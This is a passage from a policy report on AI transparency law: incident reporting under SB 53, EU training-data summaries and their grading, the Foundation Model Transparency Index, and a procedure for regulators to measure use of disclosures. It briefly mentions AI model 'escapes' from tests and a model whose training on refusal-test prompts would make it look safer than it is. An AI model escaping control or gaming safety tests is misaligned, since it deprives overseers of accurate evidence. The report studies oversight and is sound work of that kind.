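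Most of what the public knows about these incidents came from victims, outside researchers and developers' own announcements. The state had already said that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack, so the best-known case cannot be credited to the law's reporting system. Confidential reports may have had some influence, since the agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, but outsiders cannot tell. It is also impossible to know how much of the Governor's response was due to the facts developers disclosed rather than to public alarm about them.

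The recommendations have not yet changed any law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If a bill again limits most reports to cases of death, injury or enormous damage, the state might not hear about another escape, even with its new powers.

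In the EU, no change to the AI Act, the Code of Practice or the incident template can yet be traced to a developer's disclosure. The template predates the 2026 incidents. Lawmakers have discussed extending the Act to models in testing, but in September a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Officials are still using what they learn. In November the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum, a group of companies and civil society organisations that advises on the Act, on recent incidents, new capabilities and the automation of AI research. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, was pressing for global AI rules and warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack were likely to recur.

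The nearest opportunity for a change is the first review of the Code. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may update it in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the Act. If the office counts from the Code's publication in July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027. The office could then settle whether signatories must report escapes from internal tests. But signatories choose whether to sign an updated version and can withdraw at any time, so the office must consider whether a stricter reporting duty would make some leave. Those that left would still have to obey the Act, under which the duty to report such escapes is less clear.

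The AI Office also discusses the Code with companies in the Signatory Taskforce. On 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, they discussed how information about models' behaviour in real use could improve risk assessments and monitoring after release, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office could use such information to learn which tests predict real problems, then revise the Code to require those tests and drop the others. It has not yet made such a revision.

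In their safety frameworks, developers forecast when a future model will reach the next tier of risk. These forecasts could help the AI Office decide when to act. The Taskforce would be a sensible place to compare them, because one company's forecast may reflect only its own plans, while similar forecasts from several companies would suggest that the whole industry is approaching a dangerous ability. SB 53 took almost nine months to pass and another three to come into force, so legislators would need at least a year's notice to have a similar law in force in time.

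A developer that wants to avoid new rules has a reason to predict that dangerous abilities are far away. The AI Office can check for this bias by keeping developers' forecasts and comparing them with what happened. If a company's models repeatedly reach a capability tier six months earlier than the company predicted, officials should subtract six months from its next estimate and start writing the rule sooner.

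## Use by civil society

People outside government cannot order a developer to answer their questions, so they rely on what it publishes. Rights holders, such as novelists, photographers and newspapers, want to know whether a developer trained a model on their work. Journalists look for differences between what a company publishes and what it does. Campaign groups compare companies and press regulators to act. Academics develop ways of judging these disclosures and often give the other groups evidence.

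Any civil society group can publicise a poor disclosure or complain about it through the AI Office's new complaint tool, which Mätzler describes. Suing over one is harder. Shen and colleagues note that the AI Act does not explicitly let individuals sue. In California, a private party can sue over a missing training-data summary only if the omission caused it a financial loss, and it cannot claim civil penalties. A disclosure is therefore more likely to matter in court as evidence for another claim, such as copyright infringement.

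The EU's training-data summary is a good test of what civil society can do with a public document, because its legal purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

### What developers must put in the summary

The European Commission's template has three parts. In the first, on general information, developers tick a range for the amount of each type of content. The ranges are very wide, with the middle one for text running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The second covers the sources of the data, and the third covers how the developer respects opt-outs from copyright holders and removes illegal content.

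Rights holders can learn most from two items in the second part. Developers must name each large public dataset they used, with a link if there is one. They must also list the internet domains from which they scraped the most content. Most companies must list the top 10 per cent, while small and medium-sized ones must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Developers have to name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning that it exceeds 3 per cent of the combined size of all the public datasets of that type that they used. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, so the developer could leave a dataset of more than two million novels unnamed.

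Which domains are listed depends on how the developer measures size. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether to count each type of content separately or all types together. If a developer ranks domains by total file size, video sites could exclude most newspapers from the list, because video files are much larger than text.

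The Commission kept the summary general mainly because the law requires only a summary. The AI Act describes it as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the Commission concluded that a list of individual works would exceed that. The Commission also had to protect trade secrets, so it varied the required detail by source. For licensed work, developers need only disclose that they have licences and for which types of content, because the rights holders already know about the deal. Developers never have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

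The AI Office does not check whether a developer used particular works. A novelist who cannot find her website in a developer's list of websites can ask the developer, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer.

When xAI sued to block California's training-data law, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how the company trains its models. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the campaign group Open Future, argues that all the major developers train on essentially the same public data, so their lists of domains would be nearly identical and reveal no meaningful secrets. That is plausible for the names of websites, but less so for the proportions of each source and the filtering methods. However, the template does not require developers to disclose the proportions, and it covers only the filtering that bears on people's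 rights.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has developed a method for grading the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, reviewed research on the quality of technical documents and data. They found 16 qualities that recurred in earlier work, and chose six of them as the dimensions of their own assessment:

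- **Transparency** combines clarity (the information is unambiguous), completeness (nothing necessary is missing), consistency (terms and format do not change) and correctness (the information is accurate).
- **Usefulness** combines accessibility (people can find and navigate the information) and comprehension (the intended audience can understand it).

Whether a document is easy to find and understand is a narrower test of usefulness than whether it improves a reader's decision. A summary can pass the narrower test and still contain nothing that would help a novelist decide whether to sue.

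The researchers divided the document into eight parts and wrote 242 questions, which they call metrics, each testing one dimension of one part. For example, the field for the developer's name and contact details has four questions, including whether the contact is more specific than the company's general address. An answer earns 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient.

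According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the researchers multiply these points by a weight from 1 to 25, based on how important the information is. They add up the results and divide by the maximum possible score, leaving out questions that don't apply to a model. A score of at least 95 per cent earns an A+, 90 an A, 80 a B+, 75 a B, 60 a C+, 50 a C, 40 a D+ and 25 a D. Anything lower is an F.

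A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the Lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory to reward developers who disclose more. The Lab also generally assumes that a statement is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a summary with a high grade may still be inaccurate. The weights are a matter of judgment too. Ease of finding the document has a weight of just 1, although the Lab calls finding the summaries its largest challenge.

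In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure that the company had not labelled as a summary. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but the second researcher worked from the first one's scores, so this is weak evidence that two people would reach the same scores independently.

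The highest-scoring summary was for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 83 and 86. Bria AI's image model scored 87 and 95, partly because the company reported using only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. Bielik, a Polish model whose summary referred readers to other documents for its list of datasets, scored 88 for transparency but 71 for usefulness.

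Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33 and 25. When asked about its data sources, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

### Grades by developer

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public table of results, now covers 80 summaries. The Lab has graded 64 of them and is still assessing the other 16. In a preliminary analysis, it judged that another 46 models need a summary, but it could not find one for any of them.

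| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models judged to lack a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
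| ByteDance | 4 | C | D to D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |

Of the 64 summaries, 11 earned a B+ or better for usefulness. Most of those 11 came from small companies and public or open projects, and Adobe was the only large technology company in the group. The small developers had fewer people to fill in the form, so a lack of resources probably doesn't explain the big companies' low grades. But some of the small developers also had less to hide, because they used only open or licensed data.

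The count of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. One summary can cover several models trained on the same data, and the summary for a modified model needs to cover only the data used to modify it. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the related GPT-5.6 Sol. It might not need a separate one if it built Sol from Luna, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), but outsiders do not know whether it did.

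### Why usefulness scores are lower

Of the 64 graded summaries, 9 have a higher grade for usefulness than for transparency, and 40 have a lower one. For example, OpenAI's summary scored 68 per cent for transparency and 48 per cent for usefulness in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026).

| Part of the summary | Transparency (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 87 | 66 |
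| General information | 67 | 91 |
| Public datasets | 51 | 8 |
| Private datasets | 35 | 100 |
| Scraped data | 73 | 24 |
| User data | 74 | 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 93 | 71 |
| Data processing | 90 | 57 |

OpenAI's summary scored lowest for usefulness on public datasets and scraped data, which matter most to people looking for their own work. It lost points mainly for giving general answers where the template encourages detail. The description of OpenAI's scraping scored 95 for clarity but 34 for comprehension and 0 for accessibility.

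A vague summary can get a fairly good transparency grade because it rarely contradicts itself. Luna's summary scored 100 for consistency and 87 for correctness, but 58 for clarity and 63 for completeness. The first two scores raised its transparency grade, although the summary gave rights holders little information about the data.

Part of the gap between transparency and usefulness also comes from how the eight parts are weighted. If they counted equally, Luna's usefulness would rise to 58 per cent, a C, and its transparency to 71. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56 for transparency and 49 for usefulness, but with equal weights those scores would be 60 and 59. The low scores for datasets and scraping are therefore better evidence than the overall grades.

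OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) received the same grades as Luna's. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI does not specify which of the archive's many versions it used, so a site owner who finds her pages in one version cannot tell whether OpenAI trained on them. Where the template requires a list of domain names, OpenAI lists categories of website, such as "community and general-interest sites".

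The novelist might initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI scraped her website. OpenAI's categories give her no reason to change that estimate. A list of the top 10 per cent of scraped sites would confirm that OpenAI had scraped hers if it appeared there, although she still wouldn't know which pages OpenAI had used. If her site were missing, and every scraped site had an equal chance of being listed, her estimate would fall only to 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47 per cent. It should fall even less for a small site like hers, which is less likely to make the list.

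Some of OpenAI's answers are more helpful. OpenAI names its crawler, the program that copies web pages, as GPTBot, so site owners can block it and search their server records for past visits. A visit would show that OpenAI had probably copied the page, but not that it had trained a model on it. ChatGPT users can learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations, and can follow a link to the settings that control this.

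Careful readers can also find points to question in OpenAI's summary. OpenAI says it began collecting data by crawler around March 2013, but the company was founded in December 2015. The template allows only "yes" or "no" for whether a developer has licensed data commercially, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other". It also applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might present new models as updates to old ones to delay their first summaries. OpenAI's wording could similarly make it hard to tell when a new summary is due.

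### What each level of disclosure can establish

Even a perfectly completed template would not tell most people whether a developer had used their work or personal data. Shen and colleagues distinguish between describing a dataset (level 1) and giving outsiders some access to it (level 2). The table applies their levels to a copyright holder and to a person who fears a developer used her personal data.

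| Level | What the developer provides | What a copyright holder can establish | What a person can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size and types of data | The developer used works like hers | The developer used some people's personal data |
| 1b. Supply chain | How it collected or bought the data; licences, suppliers and workers | Whether it reports having a licence for a source | How it collected the data, and whether it reports asking for consent |
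| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given text is in the data | Whether a particular work is there | Whether her name or a particular post is there |
| 2b. Partial access | A sample or a section of the data | Whether that part contains her work | Whether that part contains her data |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset | Which of her works are there, as far as she can recognise them | What the dataset contains about her |

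None of these levels can establish whether the developer acted lawfully. In the United States, for example, it is still disputed whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission.

The right level of disclosure about training data depends on the goal. A customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data needs only an accurate description. A campaigner against forced labour needs to know who labelled the data and how much they earned. A researcher who wants to know whether the data represent society needs a large random sample or the full dataset. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her books needs membership queries, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires them. The EU template remains at level 1.

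Samples of training data are more useful to large rights holders than to small ones. If a developer released a random 1 per cent of its training documents, a writer with one essay in the data would have a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. A newspaper with 500 articles in the data would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Even a membership query, which asks whether a work is in the training data, can give the wrong answer. The developer could answer falsely, and checking the answer would require access to the data. A search for exact phrases misses paraphrases and translations. Testing the model's output isn't conclusive either, because a model can reproduce a passage word for word after training only on fragments of it. Authors can get around some of these problems by planting a unique phrase in their work and later testing whether the model has learned it, but this doesn't help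 with works they have already published.

Full access to a dataset shows what a developer used, but not why it chose those sources or removed others. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that transparency laws will not create accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems remain hidden.

Rights holders may get more access to training data from a court than from a disclosure law. Shen and colleagues cite *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which a US court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. But few individual authors can afford a lawsuit.

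### What developers published under California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires only level 1 disclosures and provides no template. The first version of the bill required developers to describe their datasets. After companies raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility, legislators changed "a description" to "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges in place of exact amounts of data. They also limited the law to generative AI.

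When Shen and colleagues examined compliance in January 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published disclosures. OpenAI's short document listed publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and workers, and synthetic data. This list could describe almost any developer's training data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from search to YouTube. Google acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information, but did not specify which services used them.

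Anthropic wrote the most detailed of the three documents and tried to cover every item in the law. Even so, Shen and colleagues concluded that none was specific enough to protect people's data or copyright, or to help anyone change how developers train their models. They based this judgment on reading the documents and did not test whether rights holders or journalists had found a use for them.

In its lawsuit, xAI argued that AB 2013 unconstitutionally forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. It also complained that the law does not explain how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues see this as a sign of the gap between the law's aims and its requirements. Yet xAI has since published EU summaries for two models, and both have better usefulness grades than any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A common template and the threat of large fines may explain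 the difference.

### What outsiders have achieved with disclosures

The clearest documented use of the EU summaries is to expose developers that have not published them. In December 2025, Open Future quoted the few sentences that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released about their newest models' training data, and pointed out how little they resembled the template. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries. The article drew on the Lab's search.

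By 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the Lab had found 39 summaries, including summaries from all three companies. Later that month, the Commission sent developers its first questions about copyright, including developers without a summary. Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer a formal request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

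It is unclear how much of this was due to outside pressure. The prospect of fines probably mattered more, since many developers published around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab was sharing its findings with the AI Office, which at least gave officials leads to investigate, but neither organization has said whether the findings influenced the Commission's choice of companies.

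The pressure has had less effect on quality. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, received the same grades as the one for GPT-5.6 Luna, published in July. In January, the Swiss AI Initiative was the only developer to accept the Lab's offer to discuss its grade. It confirmed the problems the Lab found and promised to take them into account in its next summary. That summary earned another A+ for usefulness, but its transparency grade fell from A to B+.

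Outsiders can also compare a summary with what they know about a company. In August, the Lab noticed that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the template has a section on illegal content. A journalist could ask xAI about the omission, though it does not prove that the company failed to remove such material.

The summaries are least helpful to people who suspect that a company has scraped their website. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, before Anthropic had published any EU summaries. The Lab later read Anthropic's summaries and found no information about which domains the company had scraped. The owner of a small forum probably could not afford to sue without that information, as Reddit did.

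As of August, the Lab had found no developer that named the websites it had crawled. The AI Office could improve the summaries considerably without a new law by requiring developers to complete the domain list already in the template. A searchable list would let site owners check for their domains and journalists compare several companies quickly. Owners of sites outside the top 10 per cent would still depend on developers' willingness to answer questions. The Commission could require developers to answer such questions when it next revises the template.

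## How to measure whether disclosures are used

A regulator has to study a disclosure's readers, as well as the document itself, to find out whether anyone uses it. Campaign groups can count the training-data summaries that developers have published and grade their contents, but those counts and grades don't show whether reading a summary led a novelist to sue or to decide against it.

The two kinds of measurement can give very different results. Suppose developers send a regulator 60 complete reports in a year. Officials read 45 of them closely and run extra tests on six of the models, but they had already decided to test four of the six because of press coverage. The developers have disclosed everything required, yet their reports led to only two extra tests. The reports may also have persuaded officials to cancel planned tests, which a count of extra tests would miss.

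### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measurement, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers only what developers disclose. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. There are 34 indicators on the data, labour and computing power that go into a company's main model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens once people use it.

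Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond to their first scores, and their corrections and additions raised the average by almost 10 points.

The final average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

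Companies earned 27 per cent of the available points for disclosing what goes into a model, compared with 46 per cent for the model itself and 49 per cent for its use. None published detailed figures on how much people use their models. Most published evaluation results, but few published enough for outsiders to check them.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
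| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |

The missing figures on overlap make even the published scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model can answer 60 per cent of new questions and 95 per cent of questions it saw in training. If a fifth of the test comes from its training data, the model will score 67 per cent. A reader who doesn't know about the overlap will overestimate its ability on new questions by 7 points. The error could be more dangerous in a safety test, where a model trained on the prompts that testers use to check its refusals could look safer than it is.

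The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers, who take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, have more use for the disclosed information. This is plausible, but four companies are a small group, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

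No 2026 edition of the index appears to have come out by early December 2026. The nearest equivalent is Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which measures how well 13 developers publicly document their models' effects. It draws on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). It covers four practices, including whether developers share usage information and report incidents. Partnership on AI warns that developers increasingly share information in private, so scores on a public index could fall in a year when regulators learned more than before.

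### Why the yearly scores are hard to compare

Much of the drop from 58 to 41 may come from changes to the index rather than a decline in openness. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same, 55 are new, and 36 are revised, split or merged versions of older ones.

Some indicators are also stricter in the 2025 edition. Earlier editions could give a company a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. The 2025 edition requires a list of the abilities the company specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore have lost points in 2025 even if its documents were as detailed as before.

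The researchers also collected information differently. Fourteen companies wrote their own reports in 2024, compared with seven in 2025. Company-written reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because companies used their reports to reveal facts that had not been public.

The average also depends on which companies are scored. In the published scores, the nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. Without the newcomers, the average would have fallen by 9 points instead of 17.

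The best evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither company repeated its disclosure in 2025. Several large developers probably became more secretive, but the drop in the average is a poor measure of how much.

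### Why a high score does not show usefulness

The index gives every indicator the same weight. A company can earn four points by disclosing its energy use, carbon emissions, water use and organisation chart, but only one by disclosing how well its model's safeguards work. An official deciding whether to test those safeguards would learn more from that one disclosure than from the other four.

A company can earn a point without disclosing the fact itself. For example, if it doesn't know how much energy its cloud supplier used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. This is fair to the company and gives readers someone else to ask, but it doesn't give them the figure.

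The format of an answer may also affect the score. In 2025, for the first time, the researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. IBM also disclosed six things that no other company did, so its score reflects openness as well as skill at following the format.

People may not find information even when it is public. For the six companies that did not write reports, the researchers searched public sources and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found for 8. A busy official or a novelist will probably overlook more than these experts did.

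The index can still be useful even though it does not measure how useful the disclosures are. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition informed the EU AI Act's transparency rules, and that companies published new facts in response to the 2024 edition. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter to ensure that disclosures provide useful information. Finding out whether this worked would require asking the people who read the disclosures.

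### The indicators that the EU dropped

The experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice once planned to include measurements in it. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, proposed key performance indicators (KPIs) for many of the commitments. They called these preliminary. For example, a developer would have measured:

- the share of the systemic risks it had identified for which its Model Report compared the risk with and without safeguards (target: 100 per cent);
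- the share of risk tiers it had not yet reached for which its safety framework estimated a date (target: 100 per cent);
- the share of relevant tests it repeated every six months (target: 100 per cent for the highest risk tier and 50 per cent for lower ones).

An official could have compared these figures across companies in minutes. But they measured whether developers had done the work and written it down, not whether anyone used the result. Developers could also have improved some of the figures by doing less. A company that identified four risks and made the comparison for all of them would score 100 per cent, while one that identified ten and made the comparison for eight would score 80 per cent, despite giving the AI Office twice as many comparisons. The draft limited this problem by listing some risks that every developer had to consider.

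The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no KPIs. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final Code. But the drafters moved parts of the copyright indicators into the main text, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

The chairs presented the new draft as simpler and more streamlined. techUK (2025), a British trade association, describes the reorganisation as an attempt to remove redundancy. A second reason was flexibility. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with room to adapt as the technology changes. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes a shift from prescriptive rules towards results,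 giving developers more freedom in how they achieve them.

The chairs may have removed the KPIs partly because they feared developers would game them. The third draft warns against "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", meaning figures that stand in for what a regulator cares about. But the second draft had the same warning alongside its KPIs, so the warning alone does not explain the removal.

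The AI Office does not appear to have published a scoring system for Model Reports since then. Officials can compare a report with the Code's requirements and the developer's own safety framework, ask formal questions and test the model. Martino Lena objects that developers' criteria are hard to compare and that the AI Office has little power over them. Mätzler looks to the first requests for information for clues about what the AI Office expects.

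The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) provides a detailed checklist for the Code's commitment on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. An official could use it to check whether a developer has assigned the four responsibilities the Code requires: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The checklist would not help the official judge whether a test of biological knowledge supports a developer's conclusion.

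Developers are also publishing their own assessments. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code.

### A procedure for measuring use

A regulator could measure how it uses disclosures by adding a few steps to the way officials already read them:

1. Before opening the document, write down the decision it might affect and what you would decide without it.
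2. List the items in the document that bear on that decision, and anything you need that is missing.
3. Rate each item high, medium or low for relevance, specificity, completeness and verifiability. Rate the whole document once for comparability, timeliness, ease of finding and intelligibility.
4. Record the follow-up each item needs, such as a question to the developer, a test of the model or nothing.
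5. Check any claim that would settle the decision, plus a random sample of the others.
6. Record the final decision and which items changed it. Return to the record after six months and add what happened next.

The first step is the easiest to skip, but it is probably the most important because people tend to misremember what they expected once they know how something turned out. In the earlier example, officials who had not written down their plans might have credited the reports with all six extra tests.

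The ratings should not be added together, because an item can be specific, complete and easy to verify without being relevant to the decision. The official should use them to decide what to do next. For example, a highly relevant item that is hard to verify may need an inspection, while a vague one may need only a question.

This would not take long. If officials receive 60 reports a year, list five items in each and spend ten minutes on each item, the extra work would take 50 hours, not counting the checks. After a year, the AI Office could see which items had changed decisions, which had only led to questions, and which nobody had used. It could publish the totals without naming companies, present them to the Advisory Forum, and use them when it reviews the Code.

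Officials may be wrong about what influenced them, so the AI Office could use a stronger test than asking them. It could give two officials the same report, with one section removed from one copy. If pairs of officials usually reached the same decision, the section probably adds little. Because two people have to read each report, the test would make most sense for the longest sections.

### An example: the training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra

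OpenAI's summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because it is public, so anyone can repeat the exercise. Suppose an AI Office official has to decide whether to accept the summary or ask OpenAI for a fuller one. If she didn't read it, she would accept it, because she has little time. The ratings in the table are this report's own, and another assessor might disagree with some.

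| Item in the summary | Relevance | Specificity | Completeness | Verifiability | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl is the only public dataset named, with no version | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Ask which versions OpenAI used |
| Categories of website in place of domain names | High | Low | Low | Low | Ask for the list of domains |
| The crawler's name, GPTBot | Medium | High | Medium | High | None |
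| Crawling began around March 2013, before OpenAI existed | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Ask who collected the earliest data |
| The summary applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle" | High | Low | Low | Medium | Ask which releases OpenAI means |

The official should change her decision and ask for a fuller summary, because the current one omits domain names that the Commission's template requires. The strange date alone would not justify a formal request, since it may have a harmless explanation, such as OpenAI having acquired older data from someone else.

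The crawler's name has the best ratings overall but no effect on this decision. It would be the most useful item in the table for a site owner who wants to keep OpenAI's crawler out.

The document as a whole gets mixed ratings. It seems to have been timely, since OpenAI published it in September and *Model Cards*, Free Systems' catalogue of developers' documents, dates the model to the same month. Most of it is easy to understand. Its comparability is poor, because readers cannot match OpenAI's categories to another company's list of domains.

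If OpenAI supplied the list, the official could check it against the company's crawling records. She might pick 20 domains at random from those that belong on the list. If OpenAI had left out one in ten, she would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one omission. Six months later, she could count the complaints from rights holders that cited the list. If there were none, the summary would have changed her decision but not yet helped the people it was meant for.

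The ratings would be very different if the official were instead deciding whether to test Astra's safeguards. None of the five items would help much, and she would need the model's system card. Free Systems puts the card at 28,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading, so it would help her to know beforehand what she was looking for.

### Writing to the criteria

Once developers know how officials rate their reports, they can write them to score well. For example, a company might report that it ran 14,212 prompts over 19 days, which looks specific, but leave out what result would have delayed the release.

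Writing to the criteria improves reports when officials ask for what they need and developers supply it. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers became more standardised and more to the point after the researchers gave them examples. Writing to the criteria becomes a problem when a developer can raise its rating without telling the reader anything that matters.

The AI Office could reduce this risk by publishing the criteria but not which claims it will check, much as a tax authority publishes its rules but not whom it will audit. It should also revise the criteria when several companies start giving the same polished answer to a question.

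Officials' ratings may also be biased. If managers judge a team by how many decisions its reading changed, the team will find more changes to record. An official who proposed a section of the form may remember it as more helpful than it was. A second official should therefore rate a few reports without seeing the first official's ratings. The index's scorers agreed on 89 per cent of yes-or-no answers, but officials choosing between high, medium and low would probably agree less often.

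### Items that officials rarely use

A record of use can also make an important item look worthless. Suppose one item changes a decision in one report in ten and avoids a loss of 1 each time, so it is worth 0.1 per report. Another changes a decision in one report in 1,000 but avoids a loss of 500, so it is worth 0.5 per report. In a year with 60 reports, officials would expect to use the first item six times and would have a 94 per cent chance of never using the second. If they kept only the items they had used, they would probably delete the more valuable one.

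Even for more common uses, a year of records is not much evidence. An item that changes one decision in 20 has about a 5 per cent chance of going unused in 60 reports. If a form has dozens of such items, a few will probably go unused by chance.

Crisis drills could help fill gaps in the record of how disclosures are used. The AI Office might give officials an invented emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights, along with the developer's real documents and a deadline of a few hours. Observers would note what the officials looked for, how long they took to find it, and what was missing. They might discover that nobody knew which employees could shut the model down or what the model could do without its safeguards. A drill depends on someone imagining the right emergency, so the AI Office should vary the scenarios and base some on near misses.

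If an item goes unused in both ordinary work and drills, the AI Office could let developers keep it on file and supply it on request. The Office should still collect in advance anything it would need within hours, because a developer may be slow to answer during an emergency or may have lost access to its own records.
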